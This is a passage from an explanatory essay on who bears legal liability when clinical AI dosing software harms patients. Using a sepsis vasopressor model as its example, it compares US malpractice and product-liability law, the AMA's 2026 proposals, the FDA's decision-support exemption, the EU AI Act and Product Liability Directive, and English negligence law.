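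The revived fraud claim points to a different risk for developers, because a clause about who makes the final decision does not make their advertising true. HeartWise's brochure promised that its assessment "[e]liminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", but in court the company called the program a screening tool that did not diagnose. A developer that relies on off-policy evaluation to advertise that its model saves lives takes a similar risk. However, patients in septic shock do not choose a hospital for its dosing software, so they could rarely show that they relied on the advertising. The hospital that bought the model would have a better claim.

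### Suing over a vasopressor dose

In the earlier example, the patient in septic shock comes to harm if the clinician follows the advice to give 0.30 micrograms and the heart is weak, or if the clinician overrides it and gives 0.15 when the heart is sound. In either case, the family's first option is to sue the clinician for malpractice (professional negligence).

Most American states define a doctor's standard of care largely by what competent doctors in the same field do, and both sides call expert witnesses to describe it. Even experts hired by the same side can disagree. One of the widow's experts in Sampson accepted the EKG as normal, while Salloum would have asked for a new one. Many intensive care doctors would give either 0.15 or 0.30, so a clinician could probably defend either dose.

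The recommendation could affect liability in some cases. A clinician who followed it despite a scan in the notes that showed a weak heart would be in trouble, and the system's recommendation would be a weak defence. A clinician who overrode it would be at more risk if good trials had led most intensive care units to follow the model, because overriding it would then depart from ordinary practice. No sepsis dosing model has reached that point.

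If the clinician was negligent, the family could also sue the hospital as the clinician's employer. Many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, but a hospital may still be liable for their negligence if patients reasonably took them for its staff. In many states, a hospital can also be liable for its own negligence, such as using unsafe equipment or having poor procedures. Installing a dosing model without asking what information it lacks could count as such negligence if the clinician followed the model's advice and gave 0.30. Salloum's complaint that the clinic used the program on the wrong kind of patient is a similar claim.

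If the clinician overrode the advice, the hospital's own negligence is harder to show. The family might argue that the hospital had good evidence for the doses the model recommended but never gave it to the clinicians.

Product liability is the main route to the developer besides ordinary negligence. American law recognizes three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a corrupted copy of the software.
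- A design defect usually means that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. The developer could have made the program ask for a heart scan before it recommended a higher dose.
- A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk, for instance that the model ignores heart scans.

Makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices generally have to warn the doctor, not the patient. A clear warning about heart scans could therefore defeat the claim against the developer and strengthen the one against a clinician who ignored it. That is fair if the warning appears on the screen next to the dose, but much less fair if it is somewhere in a long manual.

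Whether software counts as a product is also unsettled. The traditional definition covers physical goods, and courts have disagreed about programs sold without a device. If a court treats the model as a service or as information, the family has to prove that the developer was careless. HeartWise's employees entered data and returned a report, which looks more like a service, and Sampson's widow did not bring a product liability claim. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that American courts are increasingly holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do, but that fault inside an opaque model is difficult to prove.

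None of this helps a family whose relative was harmed when a clinician overrode a model that had recommended the right dose. The model had no relevant defect and did not cause the harm, so the family can realistically sue only the clinician and the hospital.

In all of these claims the family must also prove causation, usually by showing that the patient would more likely than not have avoided the harm with proper treatment. Let $p_1$ be the death rate on the dose the patient received and $p_0$ the rate on the other dose. If the dose given saved nobody who would have died on the other one, the probability that it caused a particular death is

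$$\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

This probability is above one half only if $p_1$ is more than twice $p_0$. Suppose a model's advice raises the death rate from 16% to 20%, as in the earlier example. The probability is then 4/20, or 20%. If 10,000 patients receive such doses, 2,000 die, which is 400 more than would have died otherwise, but none of the 2,000 bereaved families could win on these figures alone.

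Evidence about the individual patient, such as a scan showing that the heart failed soon after the dose went up, could change that. Some states also let families recover damages for a lost chance of survival. But lawsuits are generally a poor way to detect a model that is slightly wrong for many patients.

### Contracts that move the loss

A contract between a developer and a hospital cannot normally take away a patient's right to sue, because the patient never agreed to it. But it can determine who ends up paying. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover the other's losses from certain claims, such as any patient claim arising from use of the software.

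Suppose a jury awards a family $1 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the hospital and 10% to the clinician. Without an indemnity clause, the developer pays $600,000. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer, the hospital pays both shares, or $900,000. Courts often require very clear wording before they let a company pass on the cost of its own negligence, but a careful lawyer can draft a clause that meets this requirement.

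Clause 2.4 in the HeartWise licence divided up the work, which affected what the family could accuse HeartWise of. It was not an indemnity clause, because it did not make the clinic pay HeartWise's losses. A developer can use both, relying on a clause like 2.4 to argue that it owed no duty and on an indemnity clause to recover its money if a court disagrees.

A large hospital's insurance often covers such losses for the clinicians it employs. Doctors who own a small practice, as Nixon and Saylor did, sign the licence themselves and bear more of the risk. They also have little bargaining power. A large hospital group could refuse to indemnify the developer, or agree only if the developer hands over its test results and error rates.

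Indemnity clauses are a problem for safety as well as fairness. The developer is best able to find a missing variable or a badly chosen reward, and an indemnity reduces its financial incentive to look for them.

### The American Medical Association's proposals

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, published two frameworks in October 2026 and adopted a policy in November, none of which is law. The first framework, published on 13 October, covers agentic AI, meaning systems that perform clinical functions with some independence. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, explains that it would assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. By that test, the developer of a dosing model that ignores heart scans would bear much of the accountability, because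 the developer chose the model's variables.

The second framework, of 29 October, deals with liability. Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, presents it as building on the AMA's earlier governance guidance. The AMA gives physicians, developers and healthcare organizations separate responsibilities. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the AMA's argument that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard between AI and patient harm when much of AI's development and deployment is beyond their control. The framework also targets the indemnity clauses in vendors' contracts, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

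Becker's Hospital Review describes a similar three-way division of responsibility. Developers would answer for their design choices, data, performance claims and disclosure of known limitations. Health systems would answer for testing the model locally, fitting it into ward work and training staff. Clinicians would answer for using the model appropriately, checking its advice more carefully when the risk is higher, and recording why they relied on it or overrode it.

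The AMA's House of Delegates, its policymaking body, went further on 9 November. Bettelheim and NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* describe these demands for legislation and changes in liability:

- Physicians would have protection from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended.
- They would also have protection when they choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its recommendation.
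- If a defective product harms a patient, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor would be liable instead of the physician.
- If a hospital, health system, insurer or technology vendor requires physicians to use a particular product, it would be responsible for harmful errors that result.
- AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

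The AMA's best example resembles the case of the weak heart. An AI system makes a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician cannot verify the information it used.

The rule about mandatory tools is the easiest to defend. A hospital that requires its clinicians to use a model takes that choice away from them, and it is better placed than they are to demand tests from the developer. But a hospital can also pressure clinicians to use a tool without formally requiring it. If managers only track how often clinicians accept the recommended dose, a court would have to decide whether the tracking made the tool mandatory.

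Protecting physicians who decline advice would address the fear that juries punish disagreement with AI, but it could also leave a patient without compensation. In the case of the sound heart, the clinician wrongly rejected good advice, so the developer was not at fault and the hospital may not have been either. If the protection covered everything that followed from declining the advice, the family would have nobody to sue even if the clinician had been careless. Under a more sensible law, rejecting the advice would not be negligent in itself, but the clinician's own treatment would still have to meet the standard of care.

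A similar gap could arise when the clinician follows bad advice. Physicians would be protected whenever they used the product as intended, but the developer would pay only if the product was defective. If the developer had warned hospitals in general terms that the model might be unreliable in patients with heart disease, a court might find no defect, and the family of the patient with the weak heart would get nothing. Compulsory insurance would not help, because an insurer pays only when its customer is liable.

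In earlier principles for AI, the AMA promised to campaign for limits on physicians' liability. It has also insisted on physicians' authority. According to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, AMA policy calls for AI tools to be used at the treating physician's direction. At an AMA panel covered by Medical Economics, one speaker said physicians were "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes" and therefore needed developers to disclose what their tools can and cannot do.

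The AMA's positions that physicians should be in charge and that their liability should be limited are compatible if physicians answer for how they treat the patient and developers answer for whether the model works. This division also makes sense morally, because each party would answer for what it could know and control. But a broad shield from liability would also cover physicians' mistakes in treating the patient.

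### Replies and the effect on checking

State medical boards, which license and discipline doctors, have taken a stricter position. Jesse Ehrenfeld, speaking for the AMA, told Law360 that principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards would make the physician solely liable for harm from these tools. The AMA wanted shared liability. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, was surprised by the boards' emphasis on physicians and suggested that hospitals should be liable if they buy or install AI poorly. *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (cfelixcpa, 2026) reports that the AMA and the federation have since worked together and released the proceedings of a joint forum on accountability in November 2026.

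Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how their systems perform. According to Bettelheim, they say the "black box" nature of many systems can make flaws hard to identify. This is a reasonable concern about flaws in the training data, since hospitals may never see that data. But a hospital can run a model in shadow mode or count its dangerous recommendations without understanding how it works, and only the hospital can check how it performs on its own patients.

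AdvaMed, which represents device makers, has focused its response mainly on regulation. It wants the Food and Drug Administration to keep its current methods for evaluating devices that use generative AI, and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Monitoring after sale is one of the few ways to find errors that affect many patients slightly, so this position is relevant to who should pay an injured patient, though it does not settle the question.

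Ehrenfeld told TechNation that many companies and trade associations don't think device makers would gain most from making only the user liable, because hospitals and doctors would be reluctant to buy products that exposed them to all the risk. He was arguing for the AMA's side, but the commercial reasoning is plausible.

The most serious objection to the AMA's shield is that clinicians who cannot be sued for following the model may have less reason to check its advice. Looking up a heart scan, for example, takes a few minutes on a busy ward. The developer may also rely on a check that clinicians no longer make.

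But clinicians have reasons to be careful besides fear of lawsuits. They care about their patients, and medical boards can discipline them whatever happens in court. In the sepsis simulation, doctors stopped most of the unsafe doses with no lawsuit to fear, although researchers were watching them. The threat of a lawsuit also cannot make a clinician find an error that is invisible at the bedside. The shield would do the most harm where a short check would reveal the error but a tired clinician might skip it.

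Much would depend on how a law defined using a tool "as intended". If the intended use included checking for a recent heart scan, a clinician who skipped the check would lose the protection, which would preserve the incentive to check. But developers write the instructions for their own products, so a developer could tell clinicians to verify every recommendation independently, and then argue after any injury that the clinician had not used the model as intended. Legislators could prevent this by requiring the instructions to name specific checks that a clinician has the time and information to make.

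## The American rule that a clinician must be able to check the basis of a recommendation

Lawsuits begin after a patient is harmed, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, can often require evidence of safety before a developer sells a product. Software that helps to treat patients can count as a device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, however, Congress removed some software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a device. A dosing model that qualified for this exemption could reach patients without FDA review.

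The exemption is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software qualifies only if its developer intends it to meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns or signals from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or clinical guidelines.
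3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

The condition about independent review matters most for responsibility. It requires that the clinician be able to check the reasons for the dose, not just be present and free to refuse it. Congress in effect accepted the clinician's check in place of the FDA's. But the condition concerns the software's intended use, so a product would not automatically lose its exemption if busy clinicians accepted its advice without checking the reasons.

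Congress also excluded from the exemption any software that meets the legal criteria for the highest-risk class of device. After giving notice and taking comments, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can withdraw the exemption from other software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What the FDA asks developers to disclose

The guidance now in force, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the four conditions. It is not legally binding, and developers may find other ways to make independent review possible. The FDA recommends that they provide:

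- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the information it needs about a patient, why that information is relevant and how good it has to be;
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation studies, including groups of patients in whom the software is untested or performs unevenly;
- for each patient, the relevant facts and anything unknown, such as a missing or corrupted value.

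Two of the FDA's examples show that disclosure can determine whether a program counts as a device. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and rank approved drugs for a patient, one for cancer and one for depression. The cancer program is exempt because the clinician gets the full reports, a summary of each study's strength, and a note of which studies best match the patient. The depression program is a device because its developer doesn't provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies.

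In another example, a model trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The clinician sees a summary of the model's performance but not which facts the model took from the record, whether the developer tested it on separate data, or which variables mattered most. The FDA counts this model as a device too, even though the decision isn't urgent and the model offers a list of options.

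The FDA does not require that anyone can trace every step of the software's computation. Brendan O'Leary of the FDA said in the agency's October 2022 webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, that even deep neural networks can qualify for the exemption. An opaque model can therefore be exempt if its developer discloses enough about its data and tests. But the FDA also wants clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the particular patient, which is much easier to show for software that follows a guideline than for a neural network.

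### From the 2022 guidance to the 2026 guidance

The FDA issued its first final guidance on the exemption in September 2022. The guidance excluded software for time-critical decisions and software that gave one specific treatment instead of a list of options. Both exclusions were based on concerns about automation bias. Jessica Paulsen of the FDA explained in a webinar that people are more likely to accept a single answer as correct, and that in an emergency they lack time to consider other information.

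Many in the industry thought the FDA had gone too far. In *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device?* (2022), the law firm Ropes & Gray said part of the FDA's interpretation was narrower than Congress had intended. In February 2023 the CDS Coalition petitioned the FDA to rescind the guidance because it differed so much from the draft the public had commented on, according to the National Law Review. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* reports that Senator Bill Cassidy made a similar complaint in 2024 and that the FDA published no draft of the replacement guidance.

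The replacement came out on 6 January 2026, and the FDA reissued it on 29 January to remove leftover references to time-critical decisions.

| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Time-critical decisions | Fail the conditions on recommendations and on independent review | No longer excluded by the general test for recommendations, but still fail the condition on independent review |
| One specific treatment | Fails the condition on recommendations | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
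| Information for the clinician | Purpose, inputs, method and validation, facts and unknowns about the patient | Essentially the same |

The FDA has changed its position on software that recommends a single treatment. In 2022 it classed a program that named one chemotherapy drug, based on a diagnosis and biopsy, as a device. Its 2026 examples of software it does not intend to regulate include a program that recommends one antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA does not explain how a developer should establish that only one option is appropriate.

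The FDA still holds that clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation. Its change on urgent decisions led some readers to conclude that urgent tools could now be exempt, but Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* points out that several of the FDA's own examples rule this out.

### Would the sepsis model qualify?

The AI Clinician uses 48 recorded variables to recommend one level of fluid and one level of vasopressor for the next four hours. The FDA's guidance does not mention the AI Clinician, so we have to compare it with the guidance's examples.

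It is unclear whether the model meets the condition on images and signals, because it uses vital signs. It uses no images, and laboratory results in a patient's record count as medical information. The FDA treats a single blood pressure reading as information but repeated measurements as a pattern, and its examples of patterns include hourly heart rate and oxygen readings taken from a patient's record. Yet Paulsen said in 2022 that a program using daily readings of heart rate, oxygen and blood pressure met this condition. The model's four-hour blocks fall between hourly and daily readings.

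O'Leary said there was no fixed cut-off but suggested, as a rule of thumb, asking whether clinicians would normally exchange such information in a hallway conversation. They might well mention that a patient's blood pressure is rising, but not hundreds of separate readings. The developer could argue that the AI Clinician looks only at the current block, not the trend. That argument would be weaker if the software computed each block's figures from a stream of monitor readings.

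Software that uses age, blood pressure and lactate probably also fails the condition on medical information. These are ordinary clinical facts, but in the FDA's examples, software that analyses a pattern usually fails this condition.

The model fails the condition on recommendations as it stands, because it recommends a specific treatment. The FDA's leniency about single recommendations is unlikely to help, because intensive care doctors could defend more than one dose for the same patient.

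However, the developer could fix this without changing the model's reward, adding the missing variables or correcting the confounding. The AI Clinician's training method estimates a value for each treatment the model can choose, so the screen could show a ranked list of doses. The FDA accepts ranked lists, and one of its examples of exempt software uses a hospital patient's daily blood tests to recommend several options for intravenous fluid.

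The best evidence on sepsis treatment does not support the FDA's preference for lists of options over single recommendations, although the preference is plausible. In an experiment with 228 critical care physicians, those who saw a list chose an optimal treatment less often than those who saw one recommendation, though neither group differed significantly from physicians without AI.

The model would probably fail the condition on independent review too, mainly because of urgency. The FDA's examples of time-critical devices include software that raises an alarm for sepsis and software that recommends an antidote for poisoning by the heart drug digoxin. A vasopressor dose for a patient in shock seems just as urgent. The developer could reply that a four-hour plan isn't an alarm and that the clinician usually has a few minutes to think. O'Leary said in 2022 that even software for emergency departments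 could qualify, depending on what it did.

If the FDA accepted that reply, the developer would still have to make the recommendation reviewable. It could easily disclose the Boston records, the 48 variables and the reward, but it would have trouble with clinical validation, because the published evidence comes from past records and the guidance does not make clear whether a retrospective test alone would be enough. The FDA also expects the inputs behind a recommendation to include all material information, so a model that does not use heart scans may fall short for a patient with a weak heart.

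The 750 states are another obstacle to checking a recommendation. Each state is a group formed by a clustering algorithm, and membership of it has no medical meaning to a clinician in the way that a lactate of 4 does. The developer could instead show how many past patients in the group received each dose and how many of them died, but a clinician might mistake a difference in deaths between doses for an effect of the dose.

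The AI Clinician would very likely count as a device in the United States. Adding a button for the clinician to confirm each dose would not change this, because the FDA objects to the urgency of the decision and the single recommended treatment.

### Can clinicians use what developers disclose?

Disclosure helps a clinician check some things much better than others. A clinician who learns that the latest lactate result is missing, or that the model does not use heart scans, knows exactly what to look for. A statement that the developer validated the model on records from 128 hospitals is harder to use because the clinician cannot examine those records for confounding. Explanations have also done little in experiments to help clinicians detect bad advice.

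Clinicians have little time to check recommendations even when a decision is not an emergency. If the model updated every four hours, the clinicians looking after 10 patients would receive 60 recommendations a day, and spending five minutes on each would take five hours. The FDA allows for this by asking developers to put the most relevant information first, and it says some may need to test whether users can review the basis of a recommendation. For a dosing model, the most convincing test would include some bad recommendations, but the FDA does not ask for that.

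On a fair reading, the law does not require the clinician to validate the model, only to avoid relying on it primarily. But that seems hard to do when the model is meant to improve on clinical judgement. If a clinician who planned to give 0.15 micrograms of vasopressor reads the disclosure, finds nothing wrong and gives the recommended 0.30, it is hard to see what the clinician relied on for the change except the model.

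Critics of a strict interpretation worry that it discourages useful tools. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports the complaint that the 2022 guidance inhibited innovation by imposing unnecessary conditions. Review takes time and money, and a small developer might abandon a good product or make it less useful to avoid it. In the webinar, Mark Sendak of Duke asked whether developers could make a model predict further ahead so that the decision was no longer time-critical. Earlier warning might help patients, but a developer could also choose a longer window only to escape regulation, even if the predictions became less accurate.

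O'Leary answered the general complaint by saying that the 2022 guidance had not turned any product into a device, because Congress had set the conditions in 2016. This addresses the legal point better than the practical one. For the AI Clinician, though, any harm from delay is speculative, since no trial has shown that the system improves patient outcomes.

A loose interpretation has the opposite risk. *Clinical decision support* (2026), a post on the blog Docnotes, argues that the new guidance lets more sophisticated software escape FDA oversight as long as its developer presents it as support, avoids urgent uses and explains it well enough. The post adds that the quality of explanations will vary and that automation bias is real.

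This criticism is stronger for slower treatment decisions than for septic shock, where urgency still puts the software under FDA oversight. A model that recommends blood thinners for outpatients could have a badly chosen reward and confounded data and still meet all four conditions on paper. Its developer can ask the FDA for a ruling but can also decide for itself that the software is exempt. In that case, the FDA would not have checked the accuracy of the disclosures before sale, and a clinician who read an inflated estimate of the model's benefit would have no way to correct it.

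### What the FDA is considering in late 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or other content. A sepsis model built on a language model could be such a device, though the AI Clinician is not. The paper sets no new requirements, but Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, described formal guidance as the goal, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

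The FDA proposes to judge a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm an incorrect output could do. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), software that only gives a risk score would rank below software that strongly recommends an action, and a device that a clinician continuously supervises would be treated differently from a fully autonomous one. A vasopressor recommendation would probably rank in the middle for independence and near the top for harm.

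The FDA is also considering whether tools for patients are riskier than tools for professionals, and whether it matters if the user is a generalist or a specialist, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. These are better questions than whether a human is in the loop, because they address who can recognize a wrong answer. In the sepsis simulation, senior doctors did not stop significantly more of the extreme doses than junior doctors, which suggests that recognizing a wrong answer also depends on the error.

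The FDA is considering an approach to testing modelled on how doctors qualify. A developer would first test the device's medical knowledge and safety outside the clinic, then confirm its performance under realistic conditions. Depending on the risk, the second stage could be a study of past records, a period in shadow mode, a review by clinicians or a randomized trial. For a sepsis dosing model, a study of past records would be a poor choice because of confounding.

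The FDA received more than 500 comments, which RAPS's *GenAI* describes as offering competing advice. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging risk by independence and consequences, but wants the framework to exclude software that is not legally a device. Exempt decision support would then remain outside the framework.

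The most important idea for dosing is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards, which Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists among the paper's main points. This could work for insulin, because glucose readings show a bad dose within hours. Monitoring sepsis deaths would be much less informative, because even a hospital with enough patients to detect a modest increase could not easily tell whether the model had caused it or the patients had been sicker.

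## European and British law on oversight and on liability for software

American developers can avoid FDA review if clinicians can check the basis of their software's recommendations. The European Union's AI Act has no such exemption. Under the Act, AI software is high-risk if it is a medical device and an outside body has to assess it before sale. EU device rules require that assessment for most software that guides treatment, so a dosing model would almost certainly be high-risk. Its developer must enable clinicians to oversee the model, and must also examine the data, test the model and document the work.

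### Human oversight in the AI Act

The rule on oversight appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, part of its online edition of the Act. Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
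- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 requires much more than having a clinician present. Even if the clinician treating the patient in septic shock can easily override the model's recommendation of 0.30 micrograms of vasopressor, they do not understand the model's limits if they have never learned that it lacks heart scans. On a natural reading, the developer has then failed to comply with Article 14.

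The rule on automation bias is weaker, because the developer only has to help people stay aware of the bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether awareness is enough and argue that the Act does too little about bias caused by design and working conditions. The trial in Pakistan supports their doubt, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when the AI's suggestions contained errors.

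Working conditions fall mainly under Article 26, which covers deployers. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* quotes the definition of a deployer as a person or organization "using an AI system under its authority". On a ward, the deployer is normally the hospital. It must follow the developer's instructions. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the text in Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) adds that deployers must monitor the system and, if it poses a risk, suspend its use and inform the relevant parties.

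Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, imagine a clinic buying a system that outperforms its doctors. The clinic tells the doctors only to review the system's output, and gives each of them more patients because reviewing is quicker. They soon have so little time that they accept whatever the system recommends. The paper warns that oversight could then become a formality that serves mainly to identify someone to blame.

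Such a clinic would arguably breach Article 26, because its doctors lack the necessary support. But the article sets no minimum review time and no limit on how many recommendations one person may oversee, so a regulator would have to decide case by case whether clinicians who receive 60 dosing recommendations a day have enough time to check them.

### What the developer must examine

The other duties are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the AI Act. Several correspond closely to the faults that researchers found in sepsis models. Article 10 requires developers to check their data for gaps and possible biases, and to use data that represent the patients the system is for. Article 9 requires them to test the system against measures and thresholds they have set in advance. The technical documentation must record the main design choices, including what the system is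 designed to optimize, which for a reinforcement learning model is the reward.

Developers must also give deployers instructions that state the system's accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may be dangerous. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists further duties, including obtaining the outside assessment, keeping the system's automatic logs and correcting faults.

Article 9 of the Act requires developers to remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. Oversight under Article 14 is particularly for risks that persist despite the other requirements, so developers cannot substitute it for this work. A developer that knows its model needs heart scans, and could feasibly add them, should do so rather than rely on clinicians to compensate for the missing data.

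These duties would not catch every problem, because records can represent Europe's intensive care patients perfectly and still be confounded by severity of illness. The Act requires testing but does not specify a randomized trial. Whether an off-policy evaluation would satisfy an assessor depends largely on the separate rules on clinical evidence for medical devices, which already apply.

The AI Act's duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The law firm CMS says they will apply to high-risk AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than previously planned. Stand-alone systems, such as those that screen job applicants, have an earlier deadline of 2 December 2027.

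Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* discusses a grace period for systems already on the market by then. The duties apply to these systems only if their design changes significantly, so a dosing model sold in early 2028 could remain exempt for years. Retraining it with a new reward would probably count as a significant change, but a minor update might not.

### A claim against the developer without proof of carelessness

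The AI Act is a safety law and does not compensate patients. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), governs compensation for defective products. It imposes strict liability, meaning the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. It also expressly covers software, after lawyers long disputed whether the 1985 directive it replaces did.

The new rules cover products that reach the market or first come into use after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December because the old directive covers only products from before 9 December, so neither directive would have covered a product launched on that day.

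A developer that sells a dosing model counts as its manufacturer. If the developer is outside the EU, a patient can also sue the importer or the developer's authorized representative. A hospital can also be a manufacturer if it builds a model for its own use or substantially modifies one it has bought. However, the directive covers only products supplied or used in the course of a commercial activity, which may exclude a public hospital's own model. It also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, such as code that a research group publishes.

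A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product. Because the AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, a developer would struggle to argue that a tired clinician's acceptance of a wrong dose was unforeseeable.

Patients who sue over an opaque model usually lack evidence about how it works. Under the European Union directive, courts must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present evidence that is hard to interpret, such as a table of 750 clusters, in a form that people can understand.

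The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them, but a court must presume the defect in any of these situations:

- The defendant does not disclose the evidence.
- The product breaches mandatory safety rules intended to prevent that kind of injury.
- An obvious malfunction caused the injury during ordinary or foreseeable use.

Once the AI Act's duties apply, a developer that never looked for gaps in its data could face the presumption that a product breaching safety rules is defective. Courts must also presume the causal link if the product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect. If the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult for a patient to prove defect, causation or both, the court can presume them once the patient shows they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

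In the earlier sepsis example, a model's advice raises the death rate from 16% to 20%. If the family of a patient who died proved that the model was defective, a court might presume that the defect caused the death. The developer could answer that four in five of the patients who died would have died anyway. Courts have not yet decided whether such figures are enough to rebut the presumption, so the family would be in a better position than under ordinary rules but could still lose.

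The developer's liability to the patient does not shrink when an act or omission by someone else, such as the clinician, also contributed to the injury. The developer may still argue that a clear warning made the model safe enough, or that the clinician's mistake was the only cause. A licence like HeartWise's could not limit the patient's rights, although the directive does not stop a hospital from agreeing to reimburse the developer.

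Developers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence. It would be hard to use for confounding or a badly chosen reward, because Gottesman and colleagues published ways of looking for both in 2018 and 2019.

### What the EU left to national law

The directive does not make clinicians and hospitals liable if they only use a model. A patient who wants to sue them must do so under national law, usually by proving negligence. The directive does not affect those claims.

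The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims of this kind. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* describes it as setting common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof where a claim depends on fault. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year.

As a result, an EU patient may find it easier to get evidence and prove a case against a developer than against a hospital. That should reduce the risk of the clinician becoming a liability sink. But it does not help a patient whose clinician wrongly overrides good advice, because the product was not defective and the patient can only sue for negligence.

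### Software and negligence in England and Wales

Strict liability for products in England and Wales comes from the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which put the EU's old directive into British law. The Act covers goods and electricity. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges and lawyers, thinks software on its own probably does not count as goods, according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026). AI built into radiology equipment might be covered because the equipment is a physical product.

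The barristers at Outer Temple Chambers present the contrary argument. Traditionally, in cases such as *St Albans v ICL*, software counted as goods only if it came on something physical, like a disk. On that view, the same faulty dosing program could be a product on a disk but not as a download. In *The Software Incubator*, a case about commercial agents, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that downloaded software with a permanent licence could be goods. An English court might extend that reasoning to injuries, though hospitals that subscribe to software have no permanent licence.

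Most patients would therefore have to prove negligence. On 7 July 2026, the taskforce published its final statement on how the law applies, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, concludes that existing principles are sufficient. The statement does not bind courts, but Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on other technologies.

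Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies the taskforce's statement to medicine. Under the *Bolam* test used by English courts, clinicians are not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion supports what they did. A later case, *Bolitho*, added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis. Clinicians who do not understand an AI tool well enough, or do not properly oversee its output, risk a finding of negligence. In some circumstances they could also be negligent for not using an effective tool. The taskforce's example is a radiologist who ignores a system that is good at finding tumours.

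Expecting clinicians to understand the model could be harsh if nobody has examined it, because they would be at fault for not knowing what the developer never found out. *Bolam* should limit this, because experts would compare the clinician with other competent clinicians, few of whom could audit a reward function. The test is therefore more likely to cover known warnings and basic training.

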